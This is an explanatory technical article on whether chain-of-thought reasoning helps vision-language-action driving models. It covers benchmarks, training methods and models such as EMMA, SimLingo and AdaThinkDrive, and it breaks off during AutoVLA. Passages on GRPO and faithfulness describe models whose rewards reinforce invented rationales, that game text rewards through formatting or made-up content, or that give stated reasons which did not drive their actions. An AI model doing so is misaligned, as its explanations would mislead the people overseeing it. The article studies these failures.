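# Chain-of-thought reasoning in vision-language-action models for autonomous driving

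## Background: from camera images to a trajectory, with reasoning in between

A vision-language-action model (VLA) for driving is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs the path a car should follow. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also accepts images, and extend it to output actions as well as words. Because the model can still write, many research groups have it first produce a few sentences about a pedestrian at the kerb, a coarse decision such as "slow down" (a meta-action), or a predicted picture of the road a moment later, before it outputs the path. This intermediate output is called chain of thought (CoT), a term that comes from language models that write out their working before an answer. It can be written in words (reasoning text) or held in vectors or special tokens that are not words (latent reasoning).

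The value of adding reasoning depends on whether the goal is higher driving scores, safer driving, or a truthful explanation of what the car does. A model can achieve one of these without the others. For example, it may score a point higher on a benchmark with few dangerous scenes without driving more safely, or it may drive well while its written reasoning cites a cause that had no effect on its trajectory.

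### The planning task and the parts of the model

At each planning step, the model receives camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the state and history of the ego vehicle (the car it drives). The state is the car's current speed, acceleration and heading, and the history is a short list of its recent positions. The model outputs a trajectory, a list of future positions (waypoints) at fixed time steps, measured in metres from the car's current position. In the NAVSIM benchmark, as *DriveDPO* (2025) describes it, the input is eight camera images with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and the output is eight waypoints over four seconds. A separate controller then turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake.

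A VLA has three parts. The visual encoder cuts each image into patches and converts each patch into a vector of the same kind the language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors together with the text of the prompt, which often includes the car's speed and past positions written as numbers. Attention lets each new token (a word or piece of a word) draw on everything earlier in the sequence. The action decoder, which varies most between designs, produces the trajectory.

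The simplest decoder is the language model itself, which writes waypoints as text, such as "(4.5, 0.0), (9.4, 0.8)". *FIRE-VLA* (2026) outputs its reasoning first, then six waypoints half a second apart. Each waypoint depends on the ones before it, which *AutoDrive-P³* (2026) expresses by writing the probability of a trajectory as a product over its successive points. This approach needs no new components, but digits are an awkward way to represent motion. Ordinary language-model training penalizes a wrong token without regard to numerical distance, so when the right answer is "14.1", the penalty for "94.1" can be no larger than the penalty for "14.2". The output can also be malformed, in which case it provides no trajectory.

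Other designs use action tokens from a codebook, a finite list of short movements such as "advance 2.5 metres while turning slightly left". Designers can build this list by grouping similar pieces of recorded driving. Each movement gets its own token, the language model picks one token per time step, and a lookup table converts the tokens back into movements, which together form the trajectory. Each movement is then one that a car can make, but the model cannot output a movement outside the list. Some planners without a language model, such as Hydra-MDP and SparseDriveV2, apply a similar idea to whole trajectories by scoring every candidate in a fixed vocabulary (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026, *Comfortably Stuck*).

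A third kind of decoder is a separate generator that uses diffusion or flow matching. It starts from random numbers in the shape of a trajectory and moves them towards a realistic path over several steps. In diffusion, a network learns to remove noise added to real trajectories. In flow matching, it learns the direction in which a noisy trajectory should move at each step. Vectors from the language model guide the process. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) joins a flow-based decoder to the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and *DriveWLA* (2026) has an "Action Expert" that its developers tune further after it has learned to imitate human driving. The generator outputs continuous positions without rounding them to digits or codebook entries. But the reasoning can affect the trajectory only through the vectors the generator receives, and these may also carry a lot of other information.

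### Why reasoning was expected to help

Driving logs are repetitive and rarely contain the situations that cause trouble. A police officer waving cars through a red light, for example, may appear in a few recordings or none. A VLM has already learned about police officers and traffic lights from text and images before it is trained on driving logs, and researchers hoped that having it write out its reasoning would help it use this knowledge when producing a trajectory.

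In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count inspectability as the main advantage of reasoning in language, because engineers can check the reasoning against traffic rules, annotators can supply correct examples, and passengers can receive an explanation. During training, developers can also reward the model for what the text says, such as naming the right hazard, as well as for the path it plans.

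The same survey also gives reasons to doubt the value of reasoning in words. Differences in language may not matter for driving. A trash bin and a stalled car are far apart in language, but a vehicle steers around them in nearly the same way. Writing also takes time. Tang and colleagues cite a NAVSIM comparison from the OneVL paper, in which the version that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds per plan and the version with six latent positions took 4.46, with almost equal scores (88.29 and 88.84). A NAVSIM trajectory covers four seconds, so the plan with written reasoning arrived after the period it covered had ended.

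These pressures have led researchers to look beyond plain text. Tang and colleagues reviewed 171 papers and sorted the 130 that present methods into four families by the form of their intermediate output. Language-based methods write scene descriptions, staged plans, self-corrections or shortened versions of these. Visual-spatial methods produce future images, maps of occupied space, or crops of the objects that matter. Latent-dynamic methods keep the reasoning in vectors, for example as a compressed simulation of how the scene will develop. Externalized methods draw part of the reasoning from outside sources, such as stored past cases, traffic law, software tools or messages from other cars. Language-based methods remain the largest family and the easiest to inspect. Tang and colleagues judge latent reasoning to be closer to control but harder to verify.

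### How reasoning reaches the trajectory, and how it can fail to

Let x stand for the whole input (images, ego state and history, command), c for the reasoning and a for the trajectory. The model first samples c from the distribution p(c | x), the probability of each possible chain of thought given the input. It then samples a from p(a | c, x). Together:

p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

The second x on the right means that the trajectory depends directly on the images and the ego history, as well as on the reasoning. These inputs are still in the sequence when the decoder starts. The formula therefore allows training to produce a network for which p(a | c, x) = p(a | x) for every c. In that case the reasoning and the trajectory are two separate outputs of the same input, and deleting the reasoning would not change where the car goes.

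Agreement between the text and the trajectory does not show that the text caused the trajectory. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, the text reads "yield to the pedestrian", and the trajectory brakes. The two would agree whether the text caused the braking or the images caused both separately. To distinguish these cases, one can keep the input x fixed, replace the text c with some c′ such as "the road is clear, keep speed", and test whether p(a | c′, x) differs from p(a | c, x). The experiments in later sections are variations on this comparison.

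Designers keep the camera images x as a direct input to the trajectory a because language is poor at describing metric geometry. If the model used p(a | c), the reasoning c would have to affect the trajectory, but it would also have to include everything the trajectory needs, down to the position of the kerb. Keeping x leaves it unclear whether the trajectory depends on the reasoning.

Unless the method fetches outside material, the model computes the reasoning text c from the input x, so c contains no fact about the scene that x lacked. Any benefit from the reasoning must therefore come from arranging the information more usefully or from the extra computation, since each token of text requires another pass through the network before the first waypoint. Either benefit could be real, but a higher score with reasoning switched on does not by itself show that the meaning of the words caused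 the improvement.

Reasoning is plausible if a competent reader looking at the scene would accept it as a good reason for the manoeuvre. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the trajectory. Tang and colleagues draw a related distinction between grounding (whether the reasoning matches the scene), action-faithfulness (whether the action relies on the reasoning) and closed-loop safety (whether the car stays safe as its own actions change the situation). Each can occur without the others. For example, a model may describe a pedestrian correctly without the description affecting the path. It may also describe a pedestrian who does not exist and brake hard in traffic as a result, in which case the reasoning is faithful but the action is dangerous.

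According to the survey, weak coupling arises in several ways. Some architectures generate text and trajectory in parallel from shared features, so neither depends on the other. Some use reasoning only during training and skip it while driving to run faster. Others are credited with reasoning based on question-answering tests that involve no driving. Reinforcement learning can also weaken the link between text and trajectory when it rewards only one of them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) calls the text's causal role a critical but unverified assumption even when the text precedes the trajectory, and its experiments suggest that planners instead use ego state and history as a shortcut.

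Tang and colleagues set out two conditions that an intervention must meet before it can show whether a model's reasoning is faithful. First, the substituted reasoning must be plausible, because a model given gibberish may fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Second, researchers should look for an effect at the same level of detail as the reasoning. Changing "yield" to "proceed" should change the manoeuvre, but no one can say in advance how many centimetres each waypoint should move.

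### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs. For driving with reasoning, an example output is an annotated reasoning text followed by the trajectory that a human driver took. Song and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes, the loss, in the standard form:

loss = −(1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(yᵢⱼ | Iᵢ, Tᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ)

Here M is the number of examples, Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the images and text prompt of example i, and yᵢⱼ is the j-th token of its correct output. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1. The sum includes both reasoning and trajectory tokens, so better text or better waypoints will lower it, but no term rewards the waypoints for depending on the text. If the past positions already predict the next one closely, the loss can become very small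 without that dependence.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that has the model produce several answers to the same input and reinforces the better ones, whereas SFT trains the model on a reference answer. GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a work on mathematical reasoning. *OR Else* (2026) notes that it was attractive because it uses the group's average score to estimate how good an answer should be, so it doesn't need a second network (a "critic") to do this.

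*FIRE-VLA*, for example, rewards a trajectory with 1/(1 + D), where D is the mean squared distance between predicted and recorded waypoints. If the model answers four times for one scene, with D equal to 0.25, 0.25, 4 and 4 square metres, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the tokens of the first two answers more probable and those of the last two less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small.

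Now suppose the first answer explained its braking by a cyclist who is in the picture, and the second by a cyclist who is not. Their trajectories are equally good, so both receive +1, and training makes the invented cyclist more probable along with the path. This can happen with any reward based only on the trajectory. *FocusDrive* (2026), for example, scores the waypoints and applies the result to the entire output, including the reasoning. *LaST-VLA* (2026) adds rewards for correct format and an accurate endpoint, but neither tests whether a reason was true. Designers can also reward the text separately, but Tang and colleagues warn that a model may obtain that reward through formatting tricks or made-up content, and that without a penalty for inconsistency, the stated intention can contradict the path.

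Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48 would also have given advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) treats this rescaling as vital for driving, since answers may differ by 0.1 metres on average in one scene and by 10 in another. *DriveWLA*, however, shrinks the advantages in groups whose scores hardly differ, because updates from such groups are unreliable. *FIRE-VLA* points out that GRPO still ranks the answers when all of them are bad, and that moving towards the best of them may not lead towards a good one.

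### Scores from recorded drives

Benchmarks score the trajectory. The reasoning c appears in none of the formulas that follow.

In open-loop evaluation, researchers compare the predicted trajectory with a recorded drive and never let the prediction move the car. The classic dataset is nuScenes, about 1,000 scenes and 40,000 annotated frames, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The basic measures are average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding waypoints, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the endpoints. Take three waypoints one second apart, with metres forward and metres to the left as coordinates:

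| Time | Recorded | Predicted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5.0, 0.0) | (4.5, 0.0) | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | (10.0, 0.0) | (9.4, 0.8) | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | (15.0, 0.0) | (14.1, 1.2) | 1.5 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5)/3 = 1.0 metre, and the FDE is 1.5 metres.

Papers on nuScenes usually call the distance "L2 error", and they average it in one of two ways. One convention averages the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds, which again gives 1.0 here. The other, from a planner called ST-P3, first averages all errors up to each of those times (0.5, 0.75 and 1.0) and then averages those averages, which gives 0.75. The survey's tables list VLA-World at 0.26 metres under the ST-P3 convention and 0.42 under the other. L2 errors from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

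Collision rate is the share of predictions in which a box the size of the car, placed at each waypoint, overlaps another road user. It is less robust than it sounds. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, found that the usual grid of half-metre cells falsely registered collisions in about 2% of the real human drives. They also note that the difference between rates of 0.19% and 0.14% is two or three cases out of 4,819.

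The more serious problem with displacement error is that a model can score well by continuing the car's current motion. Zhai and colleagues showed this with a small network that received no images. It reached an average L2 error of 0.97 metres using only past positions. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35, and adding the navigation command reduced it to 0.29, below the errors of the camera-based planners in their comparison. The command partly revealed the answer, because it was set to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car was going to move more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

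Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the main cause was the nuScenes data, 73.9% of which consists of driving straight ahead. On such stretches inertia makes the future resemble the past, and the few frames in which a driver brakes for a child barely affect the average. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an L2 error of 0.83 metres, better than the 1.03 that UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner, achieved without ego status. The researchers then blanked every camera image of another planner, VAD, whose planning module did receive ego status. Its perception collapsed, but its trajectories hardly got worse, whereas a false speed of 100 metres per second produced absurd ones. The blind network's trajectories crossed the road edge in 2.93% of cases, against 1.59% for UniAD with ego status, but the benchmark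 had not measured this.

A low L2 error is no evidence that a model understood the scene, with or without a chain of thought. The lack of an improvement on nuScenes is also only weak evidence against a chain of thought, because one that helped only in the rare hard frames would barely change the average. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that the fault lies in the choice of test scenes and metrics, and that fast tests that need few resources are worth keeping.

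NAVSIM changes both the scenes and the metrics. It draws on nuPlan, a large annotated set of real drives released by the company Motional. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, its developers removed the scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. They also replaced distance from the human path with a short simulation. The model plans once, a simulated controller follows the trajectory for four seconds, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. The resulting Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) is

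PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for one with a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it. EP is progress along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a threshold, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits. A smooth, safe trajectory with 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92, but it would score 0 if it caused a collision with a cyclist.

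*S2Planner* (2026) notes that the evaluator computes PDMS scene by scene, so the score can't be recomputed from the column averages in a results table. For example, if one scene has a collision and otherwise perfect marks, and another has no collision and a weighted average of 0.5, the mean PDMS is 0.25, but multiplying the column averages gives 0.375.

Extrapolation fails on this test, where holding speed and heading constant scores 20.6 out of 100. A network without camera input, given only speed, acceleration and the driving command, scores 65.6, and the camera-based planners in the original paper score about 84. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its best model, close to the human drivers' 94.8, which leaves little room for improvement. A second version of the benchmark uses an extended score (EPDMS) that adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and a stricter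 comfort test. It also starts the car from shifted positions.

### Scores from simulated driving

In closed-loop evaluation the model drives, so its actions change what its cameras record next. A slight drift at one step becomes a worse starting position for the next, an effect that open-loop tests leave out. Most closed-loop work uses CARLA, a driving simulator with rendered streets. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes, five for each of 44 situations such as merging or giving way. According to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), each route is about 150 metres long.

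Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over routes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The success rate counts only routes finished without an infraction. Here too, papers follow two protocols. One applies a further factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly, while the other reports slowness separately. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

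Wang and colleagues used published results to ask whether L2 error and PDMS, which take less computation than full simulation, predict a planner's driving score in simulation. Across seven planners, L2 error and driving score had a rank correlation of −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since less error should mean better driving, but one this weak could easily be chance with only seven planners. PDMS had a much stronger correlation with driving score, 0.90 across eight planners. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and some planners changed order between the two rankings. SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, ranked third on PDMS but fifth in simulation, where slow driving loses points.

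Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often ignores the steering implied by the model's waypoints and steers towards the next route point instead. In some situations it does this in more than half of frames. When they turned this behaviour off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. Under the default settings, a program that ignored its sensors, drove at five metres per second and steered towards the next route point scored 48.57. If rewriting a model's reasoning in this simulator doesn't change how the car behaves, researchers first need to check whether the steering came from the model's waypoints.

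## EMMA: a written rationale followed by waypoints written as text

The simplest way to combine reasoning and planning is to have one multimodal language model write both. EMMA, from the robotaxi company Waymo, does this. It writes a rationale of a few sentences about the scene, then, in the same stream of tokens, the waypoints that give the coordinates of the path. Because the waypoints come after the rationale, the model can base them on it as well as on the images and the ego history.

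### Forerunners: GPT-Driver and DriveVLM

*GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) turned planning into text generation by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write trajectories. The model received no images. UniAD's perception modules detected the surrounding objects and predicted their movements, and the researchers converted the results into lines such as "adult at (-1.21,6.78), moving to (-1.29,10.48)". The prompt also gave the car's speed, acceleration, recent positions and goal. The model output a list of notable objects, when each would come too close, a meta-action and six waypoints.

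Mao and colleagues argued that an ordinary tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, already suits coordinates. GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits 23.17 into "23", "." and "17", so the model predicts the whole metres first and then the centimetres. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) applies this formulation to the open Qwen3 models, using a large model to train a smaller one.

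A program generated GPT-Driver's training rationales. It extended the car's current motion as if nothing were in the way, then marked as critical any object whose predicted path overlapped the extended one. On nuScenes, the model had a lower average L2 error than UniAD (0.84 metres against 1.03) but a higher collision rate (0.44% against 0.31%). The L2 result is weak evidence of reasoning because the prompt contained the car's speed and history. Mao and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the reasoning text.

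*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that takes images as input and reasons in stages. The model first describes the weather, time of day, road and lanes, and names the critical objects. It then analyses what each object is doing and how that could affect the car. Finally, it writes a plan, first as a sequence of meta-actions drawn from 17 types, then as a sentence stating what to do, with regard to which object and for how long, and last as waypoints. Human annotators wrote the reasoning examples for the researchers' own dataset, and three people checked each one.

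Tian and colleagues doubted that such a model could drive alone, because it was slow and imprecise about space. In their second system, DriveVLM-Dual, a conventional planner starts from the language model's trajectory and runs more often. They installed the system in a production car, with the fast planner on one chip and DriveVLM on another. DriveVLM took 410 milliseconds on average to run.

In their ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes), the analysis of critical objects modestly reduced average L2 error on nuScenes, from 0.49 to 0.44 metres, but barely changed the collision rate, from 0.36% to 0.35%. Adding the output of a 3D object detector to the prompt brought the figures to 0.40 metres and 0.27%, so measured positions reduced collisions more than the written analysis did. The baseline still wrote meta-actions before its waypoints, so the ablation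 did not include a model that wrote no reasoning.

### How EMMA produces a plan

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built the main model in *EMMA* on Google's Gemini 1.0 Nano-1. The model receives video frames from cameras around the car, a command such as "turn left", the car's past positions and, optionally, its speed and acceleration. It uses no lidar, radar or detailed map.

EMMA represents all its inputs and outputs except the images as plain text, including coordinates. Hwang and colleagues considered special tokens for locations, which would have shortened the output, but chose ordinary digits to make the most of Gemini's pre-training and to use one format for several tasks. With a different prompt, the same model can list surrounding vehicles as 3D boxes or trace the lanes ahead.

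The rationale has four parts. The first describes the weather, time of day, traffic and road. The second names the critical objects and gives their positions in metres, for example "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]". The third describes what those objects are doing and may do next. The fourth is one of 12 meta-actions, which the paper calls meta decisions.

Software produced all the training labels. Existing perception and prediction models picked out the critical objects, and Gemini described the scene and the objects' behaviour. A set of rules computed the meta-action from the path the human driver then took. The rules compare the car's speed now, after one second and after three seconds. If the speed falls and then holds steady, for instance, the label is "Brake, then keep low speed." All 12 categories describe speed, not steering, but the label can also mention a cause, such as a traffic sign,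 when the software identifies one.

The table below follows one scene from input to output. The inputs and waypoints come from an example that Hwang and colleagues published without a rationale, so the four rationale rows are invented to illustrate EMMA's format.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: images | Frames from the surround-view cameras |
| Input: command | go straight |
| Input: past positions | -4.09, 0.01 and -3.94, 0.01 … and -0.76, -0.00 and 0.00, 0.00 |
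| Input: past velocity | 0.94, -0.01 and 1.29, -0.01 … and 3.98, -0.00 |
| Rationale: scene | It is clear and daytime. The road has two lanes in each direction. |
| Rationale: critical objects | vehicle at [21.50, 0.40] |
| Rationale: behaviour | The vehicle is ahead in my lane and is pulling away. |
| Rationale: meta-action | Accelerate. |
| Output: waypoints | 0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01 and 2.67, 0.02 … and 31.83, 0.22 |

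The first number in each pair is metres forward and the second is metres sideways. The full answer has 25 waypoints over five seconds, one every 0.2 seconds. They imply a speed of about 4 metres per second at the start, 5.3 after one second and 6.7 after three, so the rules would label this scene "Accelerate." The past positions and velocities in the prompt already show a car speeding up in a straight line, so the model could infer much of the answer without the images.

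### Which parts of the rationale helped

Hwang and colleagues tested the parts of the rationale on an internal dataset of 24 million driving scenarios. They report the improvement in planning over the same model without a rationale:

| Parts of the rationale | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Scene description | 0.0% |
| Critical objects | 1.5% |
| Meta-action | 3.0% |
| Critical objects and meta-action | 5.7% |
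| Critical objects, meta-action and behaviour description | 6.7% |

The scene description had no effect on trajectory quality, though the researchers value it as an explanation. Of the parts tested alone, the meta-action helped most. Adding behaviour descriptions to the meta-action and critical objects contributed one more percentage point, but the researchers did not test them alone. The paper gives no error ranges for these results. In its experiment on training several tasks together, the changes in planning quality had standard deviations of almost three percentage points. If the noise was similar here, the 1.5% gain from critical objects could be chance, while the 6.7% gain from the combination would be less likely to be.

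On a benchmark based on Waymo's public motion data, the rationale reduced the L2 error at five seconds from 0.681 to 0.664 metres, or 2.5%. For EMMA+, a version first trained on the internal dataset, it reduced the error from 0.610 to 0.543 metres, or 11%. These are open-loop results, and even the larger reduction is less than seven centimetres.

Hwang and colleagues tested EMMA on nuScenes without a rationale, so the results don't measure the effect of reasoning. EMMA's average L2 error was 0.32 metres, compared with 0.35 in the same table for the small network that uses no images. When the researchers started from random weights instead of Gemini's, the error rose only to 0.37 metres. Pre-training on text and images therefore contributed little on this dataset, which is consistent with how many of its scenes are uneventful.

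EMMA reports that, once training had converged, it made no significant difference whether the model wrote the rationale before or after the waypoints. When time is short, the model could therefore write the waypoints first and stop there. A language model writes from left to right, so waypoints that come first can't depend on the rationale. If quality is the same in both orders, most of the benefit probably comes from training on rationales rather than from using one while planning. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so order may still have a small effect.

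### Two later tests: Poutine and SimLingo

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen et al., 2025) applied a similar method to harder scenes. Its model finished first in the 2025 Waymo Vision-Based End-to-End Driving Challenge, which uses rare situations such as construction sites, cut-ins and emergency vehicles. Poutine uses Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with three billion parameters. It outputs a yes or no for each type of critical object, then a short explanation, a meta-action and finally waypoints as text.

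A larger model with 72 billion parameters wrote the training explanations. Rowe and colleagues showed it the path the car was about to take, because this made the explanations agree better with the path. They also withheld past positions and the navigation command from the model being trained during the first stage, so that it would have to learn from the images instead of extending the car's motion.

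The challenge uses a rater feedback score. Human experts grade three trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10, and a prediction that stays close to one of them receives that trajectory's grade. Predictions farther away receive lower scores, down to a minimum of 4. On the validation scenes, the recorded human drives score 8.13.

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests EMMA's order of reasoning before action while the model drives in the CARLA simulator. The model, which has about one billion parameters, was trained to comment on what the car should do and why, then produce its waypoints. Unlike EMMA, it does not write the waypoints as text, so it does not test that part of EMMA's design. After the commentary, the language model processes a set of query tokens in a single pass, and a small network converts the results into coordinates.

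Both groups published matched comparisons, and both separated the effect of training on language from the effect of writing the reasoning at test time:

| Model and measure | No language in training | Language in training, no reasoning written | Reasoning written before the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine before reinforcement learning (rater score) | 7.94 | 8.12 | 8.08 |
| SimLingo (driving score on Bench2Drive) | 84.67 ± 1.52 | 84.41 ± 1.76 | 85.07 ± 0.95 |

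Poutine scored 0.18 points higher when trained on explanations, but writing them at test time added nothing. Rowe and colleagues therefore left out the reasoning in the last stage of training, when they used GRPO to raise the rater score on fewer than 500 scenes. They thus tuned the winning model, which scored 7.99 on the official test, to output a trajectory without an explanation. They do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the size of the gain from training on explanations is uncertain.

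For SimLingo, neither step made a measurable difference. Renz and colleagues trained each version three times, and the three driving scores lie within the spread between runs, as do the success rates of 67.3% with commentary and 64.8% without. The researchers state that the improvement is not statistically significant, and they suspect that chain of thought needs training data made for it. Because the car drove in closed loop, this result bears more directly on safety than EMMA's, though only in simulation.

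### What text coordinates cost

Writing numbers as text is slow because each token requires a pass through the network. At three tokens each, as in GPT-3.5's tokenizer, the 50 numbers in the EMMA example would take 150 tokens, not counting separators. A decoder with one action token per time step would need 25 tokens. Poutine shortens the output by writing only five waypoints, one per second, and fitting a smooth curve through them.

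The rationale usually takes longer to generate than the coordinates. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles*, put a typical driving rationale at 300 to 500 tokens and note that a car often needs a new plan ten times a second. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, took 1.7 seconds per plan without reasoning and 11.3 seconds with it. When the model wrote independent parts of the rationale, such as the weather and the traffic signs, in parallel, the total fell to 4.7 seconds. The reasoning reduced the average displacement error over 6.4 seconds from 3.76 to 2.95 metres, but neither version with reasoning came near ten plans a second.

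The same constraint applies to EMMA. Hwang and colleagues built a faster variant that produces three plans per second, partly by removing the rationale. Later systems such as AutoVLA instead learn to reason only in scenes that require it.

The text format also allows waypoints that no car could follow, because a language model can write any number after any other. If EMMA had dropped one digit in the example above and written "6.80" instead of "16.80" for the position after three seconds, the path would have jumped back almost nine metres in a fifth of a second. Fine-tuning makes such errors rare but does not rule them out.

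Even published examples contain subtler faults. In one output that Mao and colleagues chose to illustrate GPT-Driver, three adults are ahead and the meta-action is to move forward "with a deceleration to zero". The forward positions in the trajectory, at half-second intervals, are 0.43, 0.74, 0.94, 1.04, 1.04 and 1.35 metres. The car stops, but then contradicts the meta-action by moving another 31 centimetres towards the pedestrians in the last half second. The error is small enough to have little effect on L2.

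Several groups have kept the language model and changed the decoder. In Senna, a vision-language model makes the decision and a separate planner computes the exact points, which *Less is More* (2025) describes as an answer to the limited numerical precision of large models. *ReCogDrive* (2025) first trains its model to write trajectories as text, then freezes it and adds a diffusion planner to produce continuous positions. Alpamayo pairs its written reasoning with a flow-matching generator.

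### Why a gain from rationales does not show that the plan follows them

Training without rationales produces a different network. To write "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]", a model must represent where the pedestrian is, and it can use that representation to predict waypoints whether or not it writes the sentence. In the earlier notation, training on rationales may improve p(a | x), the prediction of the trajectory from the input alone, even if the text c has no effect on the trajectory. EMMA's similar results in either order and Poutine's score without written reasoning both fit this explanation. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest, based on methods that shorten or internalize the text, that written reasoning may be most useful as an aid during training.

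The meta-action needs a separate explanation because its label summarizes the trajectory that the model produces next. Writing "Brake, then keep low speed" before the waypoints splits one hard prediction into a coarse one and a fine one, much as the tokenizer splits metres from centimetres. The waypoints may well depend on these words, but the words state what the car will do and give a reason only when the label also names a cause.

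The labels may not give the true reason for a manoeuvre. Poutine's explanations come from a model that was given the future path and used the scene to explain it, but the driver may have reacted to something else. SimLingo's labels are better in this respect because the expert it imitates is a program that sets its speed according to a particular object ahead, so the commentary can name the actual cause of the expert's behaviour. The network trained to imitate the expert may still brake because of something else that tends to appear in the same images.

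None of the comparisons above settles this, because they add, remove or move the text but never replace a true rationale with a false one. Hwang and colleagues caution that EMMA's rationale is not guaranteed to agree with its trajectory, although they found that the two usually agree.

Renz and colleagues identified why a model can learn from ordinary driving data without using language. If an instruction describes what the expert did anyway, the model can infer the action from the images and ignore the words. They therefore simulated several futures for the same moment, such as speeding up, changing lane or driving towards a traffic cone, and paired each with its own instruction. They then trained SimLingo to predict the matching trajectory without driving it. The trained model followed 73% of such instructions, compared with about a quarter for a version that had learned only the simulator's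 navigation commands. SimLingo's waypoints can therefore respond to words when the training data make the words necessary. However, the test used instructions given to the model and did not alter the commentary that the model itself writes.

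## AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive: learning when to reason and when to act at once

Poutine and SimLingo gained nothing measurable on average from writing out their reasoning before the trajectory, but gains in some scenes could have offset losses in others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for both in *AdaThinkDrive* by sorting NAVSIM's scenes into three levels. A Level 1 scene has neither a road boundary close to the car nor an object that should influence its driving. A Level 2 scene has one of these, and a Level 3 scene has both.

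They fine-tuned the open model InternVL3 at two and eight billion parameters, making one version of each size that always wrote out its reasoning and one that never did. At both sizes, the version with reasoning scored lower in Level 1 but higher in Levels 2 and 3.

One of their examples shows how reasoning can make driving worse. In a simple scene, a model that always reasons identified an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away as critical. It wrote that the car should accelerate and change to the right lane, and its trajectory left the drivable area. A model that wrote no reasoning stayed on the road in the same scene.

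AdaThinkDrive, their eight-billion-parameter model, chooses for itself whether to reason. The overall results on NAVSIM were:

| Model | PDMS | Average time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons, after SFT | 83.3 | not reported |
| Always reasons, after SFT | 86.2 | not reported |
| Never reasons, after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 0.68 s |
| Always reasons, after reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 0.86 s |
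| Chooses (AdaThinkDrive) | 90.3 | 0.74 s |

Reinforcement learning reduced the advantage of always reasoning over never reasoning from 2.9 points to 0.6. The model that chooses when to reason outscored both, but its choices can explain only a little of its roughly two-point leads in simple and challenging scenes, because it mostly did the same thing as the model it was compared with. In simple scenes (Level 1), it answered directly 84% of the time and scored 90.7, against 88.5 for the model that never reasons. In challenging scenes (Level 3), it reasoned 96% of the time and scored 89.8, against 87.8 for the model that always reasons.

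Differences in training probably explain more. The always-reasoning SFT model has identical scores in every column to a model that skipped an early stage of training on driving questions. That stage added 1.3 points after SFT. If the fixed models skipped it and AdaThinkDrive did not, AdaThinkDrive started with an advantage. A cleaner test removed only the reward for choosing the right mode, which lowered PDMS from 90.3 to 89.1.

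### AutoVLA's codebook of movements

AutoVLA (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), built at the University of California, Los Angeles, also has a fast and a slow mode in one network. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and receives four recent frames from each of three forward-facing cameras, a navigation command and the ego state. It outputs action tokens, each of which stands for half a second of movement, whereas EMMA writes coordinates.

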